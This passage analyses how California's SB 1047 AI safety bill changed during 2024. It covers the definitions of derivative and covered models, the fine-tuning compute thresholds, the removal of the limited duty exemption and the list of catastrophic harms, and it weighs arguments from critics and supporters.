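The earliest complaint was that the bill was too lenient on derivatives. In a letter of 11 March about the bill as introduced, Chamber of Progress (2024) objected to "special treatment" for the largest existing models and the models built on them. The bill placed many duties on a company that trained a new model above the threshold, but none on a company that built on an incumbent's model. The group predicted fewer new models from newcomers and a stronger position for the leading companies. The objection has some merit, but it concerned newcomers that could afford 10^26 operations. The exemption helped start-ups with less money, because they could build on a covered model without taking on any of the bill's duties.

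The same letter objected to requiring developers to anticipate what third parties might do to their models. Wiener could not easily have satisfied both complaints. The bill could exempt people who modified a model because it made the original developer responsible. Relieving the original developer would have meant either putting duties on the modifiers or leaving nobody responsible for some modified models.

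Open-weight developers cared mostly about the second complaint. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard 2024), a personal submission to the bill's authors dated 29 April, compares a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an influential paper on fine-tuning language models, argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. If the law makes the creators of such tools liable, he wrote, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create them. He wanted the state to regulate risky uses, for example in health care and criminal justice, rather than the development of models.

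Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the bill might make the builder of a large model liable if somebody else used the model to do $500 million of damage. He thought it "practically impossible" for any builder to rule out such misuse, and expected open-source developers to suffer most.

From the New World's *Block SB 1047* objected to the clause about combining a model with other software. In its example, a model writes an ordinary email, and a criminal sends it with a link to malware. The combination would be a derivative, and the developer might be liable even though the model had done only what it was built to do. This example is weaker than it looks, because the bill counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and criminals can write their own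 emails. Still, developers who publish weights cannot know what software other people will attach to them.

Supporters answered that the bill placed little burden on most of the open-source world. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz pointed out that most open models are derivatives and so faced no requirements. If a company started from the largest Llama 3 model, he wrote, Meta was responsible for safety. Wiener likewise promised in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that "teenagers tinkering with open model weights at home" would have no obligations under the bill. That was accurate and should have reassured people who download models. But it did not reassure the developers who release them, and downloaders depend on those developers' willingness to do so.

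### The 25 per cent rule of 5 June

In his letter, Wiener had listed the definition of a derivative model among those he might change. At his town hall, according to Transformer, he said that developers would not be liable for the effects of a model that somebody else had significantly fine-tuned, and he promised an amendment to make this clear.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) added a second exclusion to the definition of a derivative model. A model no longer counted as a derivative if its fine-tuning had used more than 25 per cent as much compute as training the original. Mowshowitz, who called this "The Big Fix", explained that a fine-tuner who exceeds that threshold takes over responsibility. Below it, he argued, the original developer has done most of the work and should "still bear the consequences".

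The evidence that criticism caused this change is stronger than for most of the bill's other amendments. Wiener said in advance whom he had been listening to and which definition he might change, and then he changed it. In an August statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, he said his earlier amendments were meant "to accommodate the unique needs of the open-source community". It is less certain who chose the 25 per cent figure. Mowshowitz wrote that he had suggested essentially the same fix, so he is a plausible source, but this is far from proven. Ng's letter can't have prompted the amendment, because it came out in The Batch's *The AI PC Arrives* (2024) on the same day.

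A fine-tuner can't apply a percentage without knowing the original figure, so the 5 June text required an original developer that let others fine-tune its model to give them enough information to work out whether they had crossed the threshold. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the developer had to tell them its training compute so that they could "divide by four". Developers often keep this number secret, since competitors can use it to estimate what a model cost. The duty appeared only among the steps for releasing a model without a limited duty exemption, so the developer of an exempt model did not have to disclose anything, and anyone who retrained that model heavily would have had to guess the figure.

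A more serious gap was that the text specified when a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative but not when it became a covered model. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 10^26 operations, just enough to be covered, and fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. The new model is above the 25 per cent line, so it is not a derivative. Whether it is covered depends on whether the original training counts. If it does, the total is 1.3 × 10^26 and the fine-tuner has the full set of duties, provided the computing was worth more than $100 million. If only the fine-tuner's own operations count, the model is far below the threshold and neither company is responsible for it. The first reading is more natural, but a company about to spend $30 million on fine-tuning would have wanted the text to state it.

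Mowshowitz also wanted the bill to state that "fine tuning" included continued pretraining. The bill's definition probably did cover this, since it referred to any training on new data that adjusted the weights after initial training.

The rule would have freed original developers from responsibility for very few models. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, wrote that more than 99 per cent of the computing time in training a model generally goes into the base model, the general-purpose text predictor that developers then fine-tune for a particular job. If ordinary fine-tuning takes less than 1 per cent, few developers would reach the 25 per cent threshold. The amendment removed absurd cases, such as responsibility for a rival's model trained with ten times the original compute, but left the original developer responsible for nearly every fine-tune made in practice.

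### The fixed line of 3 × 10^25 operations

The privacy committee's amendments, published on 20 June, dropped the percentage. A covered model was now either a newly trained model that met the 10^26-operation and $100 million conditions, or a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model.

Lesser modifications produced a "covered model derivative", the new term that replaced "derivative model". It had four kinds:

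- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, such as access to new tools or the removal of safeguards;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

A model fine-tuned with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations fitted both definitions, but this drafting error would not have mattered in practice. More importantly, a heavily fine-tuned version of a covered model was now expressly a covered model itself, which closed the gap in the 5 June text. The new term also required a derivative to come from a covered model, which closed the loophole of starting from a small one.

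In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained most of its amendments but not why it preferred a fixed number to a percentage, and it didn't connect the change with any critic. A fixed number was easier to apply, because a fine-tuner could count its own operations and would need to know only whether the original model was covered, not how much compute had gone into it, so the committee deleted the disclosure duty. A single number was also easier for a regulator to update, and the committee wanted the Frontier Model Division to set the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

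The two rules produce similar results for the smallest covered models but very different results for larger ones. The costs below are based on a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations.

| Compute used to train the original | 25 per cent line (5 June) | Cost of reaching it | Fixed line (20 June) | Share of the original | Cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $25 million | 3 × 10^25 | 30 per cent | $30 million |
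| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | $100 million | 3 × 10^25 | 7.5 per cent | $30 million |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $250 million | 3 × 10^25 | 3 per cent | $30 million |

The two cutoffs are equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For larger models, the fixed cutoff released the original developer and put duties on the fine-tuner after less fine-tuning compute. For example, a company that fine-tuned a 10^27-operation model with 5 × 10^25 operations, or 5 per cent of the original compute, would have made a derivative under the 5 June rule and had no duties before training. The committee's rule would have made it a developer with all of those duties. The staff described the fixed cutoff as nearly a third of the original compute, but that was true only for models close to the 10^26 threshold, and the share would have kept falling as developers trained larger models.

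The fixed threshold was therefore better than Wiener's for makers of very large open-weight models, but worse for well-funded companies that specialised in adapting other people's models.

The $30 million in the table is a calculation, not a figure from the bill. The June text applied the $100 million condition only to newly trained models and set no dollar floor for fine-tuning. As computing became cheaper, a new model would therefore have needed more operations to be covered, while fine-tuning would have been covered at a lower cost. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $25 million, a company could spend $95 million training a new model with 3.8 × 10^26 operations and stay outside the law, while another that spent $7.5 million fine-tuning an existing covered model would come under it. At a price of $10 million, crossing the fine-tuning threshold would have cost $3 million, which many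 start-ups could raise. Wiener had added the $100 million condition to protect small companies, but those that fine-tuned models had no such protection until he added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning in August.

### The copying loophole and the definition of "developer"

The committee's staff had found another flaw in the old definition. It counted unmodified copies as derivatives, which the bill exempted from most of its requirements, and did not specify that someone other than the original developer had to own or run the copy. A developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other machines, and argue that the copy was an exempt derivative.

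This argument probably would not have worked, because the original developer had already owed the pre-training duties, and its pre-release duties extended to harm from derivatives. But every company that offers a model to the public runs copies of it on many machines, so any of them could have made the argument, and closing the loophole had no downside. The committee closed it by making developers responsible for both covered models and covered model derivatives. The staff presented the loophole as a defect they had noticed themselves and quoted no outside critic on it.

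The staff gave a similar explanation for rewriting the definition of "developer". The old definition covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with exceptions that included computing clusters, infrastructure platforms, application developers using models from elsewhere, and end users. The staff worried that if OpenAI bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model, OpenAI might be exempt as a computing cluster. That reading seems strained, since the bill defined a cluster as a set of machines and a developer as a person. The first half of the old definition caused a more practical problem. Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model, even briefly, arguably created a model and certainly owned a copy of one, so they had to rely on the exceptions to be sure of having no duties.

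The new definition of a developer covered only a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either by training it with enough compute or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough compute. The staff described these as the people in a position to comply. The definition had no exceptions because it already left out people who fine-tuned a model with less compute, websites that hosted other people's models and businesses that only used them.

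The narrower wording created its own awkward cases. Ownership no longer mattered, so a company that bought a covered model from a failing laboratory would apparently not have become its developer, even if it ran the model commercially for years. Another case arose if one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and a second added 2 × 10^25. The total exceeded 10^26, but the original was not a covered model and neither company had done enough training to reach a threshold by itself.

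### How little fine-tuning changes a model

The committee's staff had a more fundamental doubt about the threshold they were publishing. Below that threshold, the original developer was responsible for the safety of whatever others made from its model, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

They supported this by comparing numbers of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The staff warned that the leak might not be entirely reliable but thought the figure was in the right range. OpenAI's guidance for customers stated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training. Each token takes about the same amount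 of computing in training and fine-tuning, so token counts are a fair stand-in for compute. If the original developer is responsible for fine-tuning up to 30 per cent of the original training, the limit for a model like GPT-4 is about 4 trillion tokens, which is roughly 20 million times the amount that begins to change its behaviour.

Howard gave the example of Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that followed the Chinese government's line on political questions. When the researcher Leonard Lin asked it about detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, it called them a complete lie. Other developers fine-tuned it into a model called Dolphin, using about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. Dolphin answered the same question by describing the detention of an estimated one million or more people. Qwen 2 was too small for SB 1047 to cover. If it had been covered,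 the 25 per cent threshold would have required about 800 times as much fine-tuning before responsibility passed from Alibaba to Dolphin's developers.

Both examples concern behaviour, while the bill was about dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand tokens can change a model's tone or opinions, and can also stop it from refusing harmful requests. Teaching a model that had not learned biology to design a pathogen would presumably take far more. The comparison therefore exaggerates how easily a stranger could make a harmless model dangerous, though it fairly represents how easily they could remove the safeguards from a model that already had dangerous abilities.

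The staff's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold as evidence accumulated. This would have been of limited help, because the same threshold determined both when the original developer's responsibility ended and when the fine-tuner's duties began. If the Division had lowered it to match the amount of fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour, hobbyists who fine-tuned a downloaded copy would have become developers, required to write a safety protocol and, from 2028, to hire an auditor. Leaving it high would have kept original developers responsible for changes they had no part in. Two separate thresholds could have avoided this, but nobody would have been responsible for models fine-tuned by an amount between the two.

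In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written after the committee rewrote the bill, Ng complained that an unelected body could "arbitrarily change" the fine-tuning threshold and so require even small teams to hire auditors. "Arbitrarily" was unfair, since the committee had tied any change to scientific evidence and recognised standards. But the danger to small teams was real, because the staff's own token comparison supported a lower threshold, and in June the bill had no dollar floor to stop the Division from lowering it a long way.

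### Could the original developer answer for everything below the line?

The June rewrite limited some of the original developer's duties to derivatives that the developer controlled, including the duties to protect models from theft, report safety incidents and shut copies down. The two hardest duties had no such limit. The developer still had to identify tests sufficient to show that covered model derivatives posed no unreasonable risk, and put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. For open-weight developers, these two duties mattered most because outsiders would make most of the derivatives.

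Opponents wanted liability to rest with the user who meant to do harm. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued for this in June, though it acknowledged that the recent amendments took "important steps" for the open-source community. Y Combinator took the same position that month in a letter that more than 100 start-ups signed. Ari Kagan, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, had responded to this argument earlier, at the town hall. Kagan said that the harms were already illegal and that one more law would not deter a terrorist organisation planning mass murder. For risks of this size, Kagan argued, the state could not simply wait and prosecute somebody afterwards.

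If punishing the user won't work, the obvious alternative is to hold the original developer responsible. It supplied most of the abilities that a cheap fine-tune brings out. It also makes the one irreversible decision, which is to release the weights, since they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Before release, it can learn a good deal by attacking its own model. The spring versions of the bill required the developer's tests to include fine-tuning by outside experts trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities. The committee shortened this to an assessment of the risks from post-training modifications, but the same experiments would have been the natural way to do it. Both these experiments and misuse are affordable because small fine-tunes are cheap.

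This is a good argument for holding the original developer responsible for modifications that take a few computers and a few days, but it is much weaker for fine-tunes near the compute threshold. A fine-tune with 2 × 10^25 operations costs $20 million at the price used above, and no developer can run many of those as experiments or guess what data a well-funded stranger would choose. The bill required only reasonable precautions, so a court could have expected less of a developer the further a derivative had moved from the original. But neither June text required courts to do this, so a company would have had to decide whether to publish its weights without knowing if they would.

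Howard and Mowshowitz agreed that anyone can quickly and cheaply undo the safeguards in an open-weight model, but they drew opposite conclusions. Howard concluded that requiring developers to show a large model was safe before release amounted to a ban on releasing it, whatever Wiener intended. Mowshowitz thought that if a developer's responsibility ended at the first fine-tune, it would have no responsibility at all, because it could add safeguards for show and leave others to remove them.

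Howard's conclusion is too strong for a model that stays harmless after determined fine-tuning, because its developer could have published the test results and then the weights. For a model that has a dangerous ability, he was probably right. Wiener had told open-source developers in his open letter that in that case they would need to install reasonable safeguards. Howard replied that developers can install safeguards in a system but have no equivalent for a bare set of weights. Without lasting safeguards, the developer would have had to keep the weights private. Many supporters would have considered that the correct result, but Wiener did not say so in the letter.

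As an alternative, Howard proposed regulating deployed systems, meaning products and services that use a model. The threshold would apply to the total compute of all models in the system, including merged and fine-tuned ones, and whoever ran the system would be responsible for it. This would have eliminated the problem of derivative models. Howard (2024), in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, acknowledged that such a law would prevent well-meaning people from causing accidental harm but would not stop bad actors. He argued that lawmakers therefore had to choose between tighter control by a few companies and wider access for good and bad users alike.

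He also believed that the bill as written covered neither base models nor their derivatives. He argued that a base model only predicts missing words, so it did not "influence physical or virtual environments" as the definition of artificial intelligence required, and that the systems built from it had too little training of their own to reach the threshold. But the definition required only that outputs *can* influence an environment, and text that a person reads and acts on surely meets that test.

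Besides adding the dollar floor, the August amendments dealt with chains of fine-tuning. Suppose ten groups in turn each add 2 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model. Together they add 2 × 10^26, but no single group crosses the threshold. The June text left it unclear whether the other nine groups' operations counted toward the last group's total. Calvin explained that under the August text only a person's own fine-tuning would count, and that ordinary legal standards would deal with groups that split up a run on purpose. This protected people who download models with an unknown history. It also meant that the original developer could remain responsible for a model even if strangers had contributed more of its training than the developer had.

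Another August change narrowed the original developer's responsibility by limiting critical harms to those its model had caused or "materially enabled". The developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. This excluded the email and malware example, along with modified models that drew little from the original. A developer would still be responsible if its model supplied the dangerous knowledge, even if a stranger had removed the safeguards with 100 examples.

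## The limited duty exemption and its removal

Until June 2024, a developer could avoid most of SB 1047's duties for a model above the bill's thresholds by showing that the model was harmless. The bill first called this finding a "positive safety determination" and, from 16 April, a "limited duty exemption". For open-weight developers, it was the clearest way to avoid responsibility for other people's fine-tunes. The Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in June, relying partly on an objection that staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee had rejected in April.

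### Clearing a model before training

Developers can't test a model before it exists, so the bill let them compare it with another model. Under the California Legislature's 16 April text, a developer could exempt a planned model if it would score lower than a reference model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference model could be one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a covered model that already had an exemption.

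Because exempt models could serve as references, one company's tests could help many others qualify for exemptions. Suppose a laboratory trained the most capable model in the world, tested it thoroughly and found nothing dangerous. Once that model was exempt, every developer planning a weaker one could cite it, and only the company with the most capable model would have to justify an exemption without a reference.

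The exemption's wording was strict. A planned model expected to score below its reference model on nineteen benchmarks but half a point above it on the twentieth did not qualify. Read literally, the exemption also excluded a model expected only to match its reference, because the bill required lower scores. The bill did not define "manifestly" either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) did not rule out a critical harm even from GPT-4, so the use of a 2023 model as a reference could be disputed, and a cautious company would have chosen an older, weaker one.

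It was also unclear whether a successful comparison was enough to qualify a model for the exemption. The definition of the exemption required the developer to be able to rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. Under the clause on comparisons, a developer "may determine" that a model qualifies if it falls below the reference. The natural reading is that the comparison was enough, but a prosecutor could have argued that the developer needed further evidence.

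The 5 June amendments then left half of the comparison undefined, apparently by accident. That half used the benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model, and the definition mentioned benchmarks only in the similar-performance test, which Wiener deleted that day. The California Legislature's 5 June printing kept the cross-reference, although the definition no longer mentioned any benchmarks. A court might have supplied the usual benchmarks, or ignored that half and considered only general capability. The committee struck out the whole clause two weeks later.

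A developer did not have to wait for a reply after sending its certificate to the Frontier Model Division. Developers granted themselves the exemption, and the state's main check was the threat of a lawsuit if a developer's finding was unreasonable.

### Clearing a model after testing

A developer without an exemption could still qualify for one after training by passing the tests in its safety and security protocol. It then had to send the Division a certificate with the results no later than 30 days after release. The developer of the most capable model at the time could realistically qualify only through testing, since there was no stronger model to compare it with.

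Under the limited duty exemption, a developer needed no protocol, shutdown capability, safeguards before release or annual certificate. The developer still had to follow the rule on uniform prices if it sold access to the model, and to report some safety incidents, such as the model acting on its own in a way that made the use of a hazardous capability more likely. Theft of the weights no longer counted as an incident once the model was exempt.

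The protection for good-faith errors lasted only until 30 days after training. The duty to test after training applied only to models without an exemption, so a developer that had exempted its model in advance did not have to check for a mistake. It would probably have run ordinary benchmarks anyway and noticed if the model was much better than planned, but it might easily have missed an unexpected skill in virology.

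After those 30 days, the outcome depended on whether the exemption had been reasonable given the risks that others had identified by the time of release. On the natural reading, dangers that researchers discovered after release did not affect whether it had been reasonable.

### The catch-22 objection

In its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the bill made training a covered model impossible. The argument ran as follows:

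- A developer must make a positive safety determination before it starts training.
- To make that determination, it has to test the model.
- To test the model, it has to train it first.
- So it can never start.

The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models. If the first step of its argument had been correct, the bill would have banned every model it covered.

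The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, replied that the first step was wrong. The bill required a developer to "determine whether it can make" the finding, and the developer was free to conclude that it couldn't, as the staff expected most to do. It could then train the model under safeguards such as security for the weights and the ability to shut the model down.

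This is a good answer, and the coalition's own letter supports it. The coalition had written that a developer needs to test a model "by training it in a controlled environment", and the safeguards roughly described such an environment.

The staff could also have criticized the second step. The comparison with a weaker or already exempt model was included so that a developer could make the finding without testing the new model. A company planning a model expected to score well below the best existing ones needed a forecast of its scores, and developers already make such forecasts from smaller training runs before paying for a large one.

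Part of the objection still applies to frontier developers. Even with safeguards in place, they could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, so they had to judge the risk of a model whose abilities nobody yet knew. But a developer can keep that risk low without knowing what the model will be able to do, by guarding the weights closely and giving outsiders no access until testing is finished. The bill therefore required a difficult forecast but still allowed training, and the Chamber was wrong to call this a ban.

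### From "shall" to "may"

CalChamber continued to describe the bill in the same way after the hearing, although the staff had just corrected that reading. On 5 April, it told its members that SB 1047 would require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training".

Wiener's amendments of 16 April replaced "shall determine" with "may determine", which made it much harder to argue that the bill required a safety determination for every model. In the digest, the official summary printed at the head of the bill, "require" became "authorize". Renaming the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption" also helped, because the old name sounded like a safety certificate that every model needs, whereas an exemption is plainly optional for a developer.

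The timing and wording both suggest that Wiener was answering the Chamber's misreading, but the printings don't record motives. The Senate staff had also asked for clearer definitions in the bill, and that request alone may have prompted the change.

Most of the mechanism stayed the same under its new name. The bill kept the standard of proof, the comparison, the certificate and the good-faith clause, and still required testing after training. One clause kept the old term by mistake, requiring tests to show whether a developer could make a "positive safety determination", which the bill no longer defined.

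The change from "shall" to "may" on 16 April relieved frontier developers of an assessment they expected to fail. The March text required them to determine whether a model qualified for the exemption, and a developer that skipped this step broke the law even if it then followed every safeguard. After the change, a developer could go straight to the safeguards.

### Why the Assembly committee abolished the exemption

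The Chamber repeated the catch-22 argument in a June letter to the Assembly's privacy committee. It adopted the new term "limited duty exemption" and referred to "reasonable assurance", the standard of proof Wiener had introduced on 5 June, but still claimed that a developer "cannot train a model until such a determination is made". This was untrue, because the determination had already been optional under the bill for two months.

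This time the argument worked. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length to explain why the exemption put developers "in an impossible position". They added that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". They did not mention that a developer could decline to make the assessment, or could make it after testing the finished model.

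The staff also objected to the exemption on principle. They wrote that SB 1047 assumes advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, and that "it makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". They argued that every developer of a covered model should have a governance programme and perform a basic risk assessment.

This argument changed the purpose of the threshold. Wiener had defended 10^26 operations as the point at which testing became prudent. On that view, a model above the threshold might be dangerous, and the exemption let its developer show that it wasn't. The Assembly staff treated size itself as the reason for the duties, which left no basis for exempting individual models. But they accepted that models of that size might turn out to be harmless, in which case the Frontier Model Division could raise the threshold. A threshold, however, can't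 separate a harmless model from a dangerous one trained with the same compute.

A better argument for removing the exemption was that a company could have exempted its own model to avoid the outside audits that the committee was also making compulsory from 2028. The developers most inclined to cut corners would have had a strong reason to claim the exemption. The staff described it as a way for developers to "self-certify", which hints at this concern, but they did not develop the point.

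The Chamber's influence on this amendment is unusually well documented, since the staff quoted its letter as a reason for the change. Yet the Chamber can hardly have wanted the result. It had complained that the exemption was impossible to obtain, and the committee responded by making the full set of duties unavoidable. The letter gave the staff a convenient justification, but they had their own argument for abolition and were trying to simplify the bill throughout, so they would probably have removed the exemption even without the letter.

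### The hearing of 18 June

In his opening remarks, Wiener accepted the amendments, "including the removal of limited duty exemption", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He gave no reason for agreeing to that change. He then described the bill as requiring "basic safety evaluation", which the large laboratories already said they were doing or intended to do. If he believed that, losing the exemption would have seemed a small concession, because responsible companies would carry out the duties it lifted anyway.

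Ronak Daylami, who spoke for the Chamber, said her organisation was still reviewing the amendments, which she called the most substantial so far. She appreciated that they had turned the bill into "a more straightforward list of requirements". But she remained strongly opposed and still objected to "impossible pre-training requirements", now singling out the ability to shut a model down. The catch-22 argument no longer applied once the exemption was removed, but the people who had made it still opposed the bill.

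Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it wanted a bill "that is clear that people can actually follow", a priority she traced to her earlier work as a regulatory lawyer. Simplicity was probably the strongest practical argument for removing the exemption. Its removal eliminated two procedures for reaching the same finding, two certificates, a safe harbour for errors and a definition of when reliance was unreasonable.

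The speed of the change left little time for review. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, said people had been standing outside his office the day before, trying to work out what the amendments did. He called them "a big rewrite" and wanted more time to hear from the companies affected. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the schedule and pointed out that the bill would go to another committee. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the members passed it with no votes against.

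### The duties in the 20 June text

The committee's text applied one set of duties to every covered model but made some of those duties lighter. It replaced the flat prohibition on starting to train while an unreasonable risk remained with a requirement to take other reasonable measures to prevent such risks. Developers had to consider official guidance but no longer had to implement all of it. Frontier laboratories, which had never expected to qualify for an exemption before training, arguably benefited on balance.

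Under the 5 June text, a laboratory that tested its finished model and found nothing dangerous was exempt from most duties. The 20 June text removed this exemption, so a laboratory had to keep safeguards in place, certify its compliance every year and, from 2028, pay an auditor, even if its tests found nothing dangerous.

The new text was also slightly circular. It required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause a critical harm "before using" it, but most such assessments consist of running the model, which is using it in the ordinary sense. A sensible court would have read the clause as referring to use beyond testing, and the ban on dangerous models a few lines later did refer specifically to commercial and public use. The committee had just removed the exemption because it relied on developers judging a model too early, so it should still have drafted this clause more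 carefully.

### A developer behind the frontier

The removal most hurt companies whose models were large enough for the bill to cover but well behind the best. Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and in 2026 a company planned to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a market price of $120 million. A year earlier, a larger laboratory had trained a model with 10^27 operations and found no hazardous capability in testing. The company expected its model to score lower on every benchmark.

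The larger laboratory could have relied on an exemption under the 5 June text, but the 20 June text contained no exemptions.

| Stage | 5 June text, with an exemption | 20 June text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Compare the planned model with the exempt one; certify the basis to the Frontier Model Division | Secure the weights; build a shutdown capability; write a safety and security protocol with tests that outsiders could replicate; put senior staff in charge of it; send the Division a copy |
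| Before release | No duties | Assess whether the model could cause a critical harm; install reasonable safeguards, including against harm from other people's fine-tunes; make the model's actions traceable; from 2028, obtain an auditor's certificate |
| Within 30 days after release | No certificate due | Certify compliance to the Division |
| Every year | No certificate due | Review the protocol and safeguards; certify compliance again |
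| After a safety incident | Report only some kinds of incident | Report every kind, including theft of the weights |

The work in the first column would take a small team a few weeks, assuming the broken reference to benchmarks caused no trouble, while the work in the second would require a permanent compliance programme.

Chris Painter told the committee that testing the models then available for dangerous abilities took weeks rather than months, and he estimated the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions. Painter was policy director of METR, a nonprofit that runs such tests and takes no position on legislation. For the company in this example, a $500,000 test would add about 0.4 per cent to its computing costs, and a $5 million test about 4 per cent. Staff, security and audits would cost extra, but a company guarding a $120 million asset will already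 have paid for much of the security.

A company of that size could afford these sums. The duties were also flexible, because security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" and safeguards only had to be reasonable. A company whose model was clearly weaker than another laboratory's well-tested model could have written a short protocol, pointed to that laboratory's results and explained why little more was necessary. It would still have needed its own tests, because the protocol had to specify tests and results sufficient for both the model and its derivatives.

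The exemption made a much greater difference if the company planned to publish its weights. It let the company release them with no duties for later fine-tunes. Without it, the company had to judge before release what others might do to the model, which no amount of testing could make certain, and defend that judgement for as long as the weights were available.

A witness from a San Diego company that forecasts local weather for farmers and wineries illustrated the problem at the hearing, without mentioning the exemption. The witness admitted that the bill did not cover the company's current model. But weather models need a great deal of computing, and the company might one day spend $100 million on training one. Such a model would score very low on general benchmarks, so it would have qualified for an exemption almost automatically under the spring texts. Under the committee's text, the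 company would have had to write a protocol explaining how it would prevent the model from causing mass casualties.

### Did the removal add any safety?

Two weeks before the committee removed the exemption, Mowshowitz, commenting on the 5 June text, praised it as an excellent way of dealing with false positives, meaning large models that turn out to be harmless. If a model was behind others already known to be safe, he wrote, "all you had to do was point that out". He complained that people had "willfully misrepresented that clause over and over". He also played down the new $100 million condition, arguing that a developer just below that amount could have used the exemption anyway. That argument no longer held once the exemption was gone, and the cost condition was the main protection left for companies behind the frontier.

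Not all of the bill's supporters welcomed the removal. Critics of the change argued that it would make compliance noticeably more expensive without improving safety, and that the extra cost would fall on the companies that posed the least danger. If a laboratory has tested a strong model and found it harmless, the public learns very little from tests of a weaker one. The exemption also gave companies a reason to develop good tests, since a convincing result freed them from further duties.

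That case is persuasive for a model that is weaker in every respect, but the comparison could not establish this. It used general benchmarks and general capability, and dangerous abilities can be specialised. A company could train a mediocre chatbot on an unusually large collection of virology data and get a model that scored below its reference on every common benchmark but contained far more information about pathogens. Wiener himself had defended the compute threshold partly on the grounds that individual abilities are hard to predict. Under the 5 June text, the company could arguably have claimed an exemption before training and never tested the model for dangerous abilities.

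Chains of exemptions had a similar weakness. If the first laboratory's tests had missed a hazardous capability, every developer that relied on its exemption would have repeated the mistake, and none would have had a duty to check. The 5 June text also used exempt models as a baseline. It counted a capability as hazardous only if harm would be much harder to cause without a covered model that did not qualify for an exemption. A mistaken exemption could therefore have made a later dangerous model look less dangerous by comparison.

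The removal probably added some safety in cases that the committee's staff did not discuss, but the reasons they gave for it were weaker. The Chamber objected only to the finding before training. The committee could have fully met that objection by abolishing the finding and keeping the exemption for models that had passed their tests. A laboratory would then have had to examine a real model before claiming anything about it, and this would also have caught the chatbot with the virology data. The company in the example would have paid for one round of tests and then been free to publish its weights. The weather forecaster would have needed only a very short protocol before training, and could have dropped it once the model passed its tests.

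## The harms covered and the standard of proof

With the exemption gone, every developer of a covered model had to guard against the same list of four catastrophic harms. The June amendments rewrote three of the entries and changed how confident a developer had to be that its model would not cause one of these harms or help someone else cause one.

### The four harms

The table below starts from the March text, which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised for its April hearing. The Penal Code is California's main criminal statute.

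| Harm | March and April texts | 5 June text | 20 June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage | Unchanged | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage |
| Crime by an autonomous model | At least $500 million of damage from conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it | The human must have the necessary mental state, and the conduct must cause bodily harm, theft or harm to property | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from conduct that would be a serious or violent felony |
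| Anything comparable | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave threats | Other grave harms |

In the spring list of harms, the entry on cyberattacks counted only damage in dollars. If a cyberattack had cut the power to several hospitals, killing 300 patients and causing $80 million in repairs and lost business, it would have fallen outside that entry unless a court assigned a dollar value to the deaths. A prosecutor would otherwise have had to rely on the entry for comparable threats. The Assembly's privacy committee closed this gap by adding mass casualties to the entries on cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Its staff did not explain the addition or connect it with any critic.

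The bill never defined "mass casualties", so a developer could not tell whether the term required ten deaths or a thousand, or whether injuries counted. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". An attack on the Texas power grid would therefore have been covered only if it qualified as a comparable harm, even if the model was developed in California.

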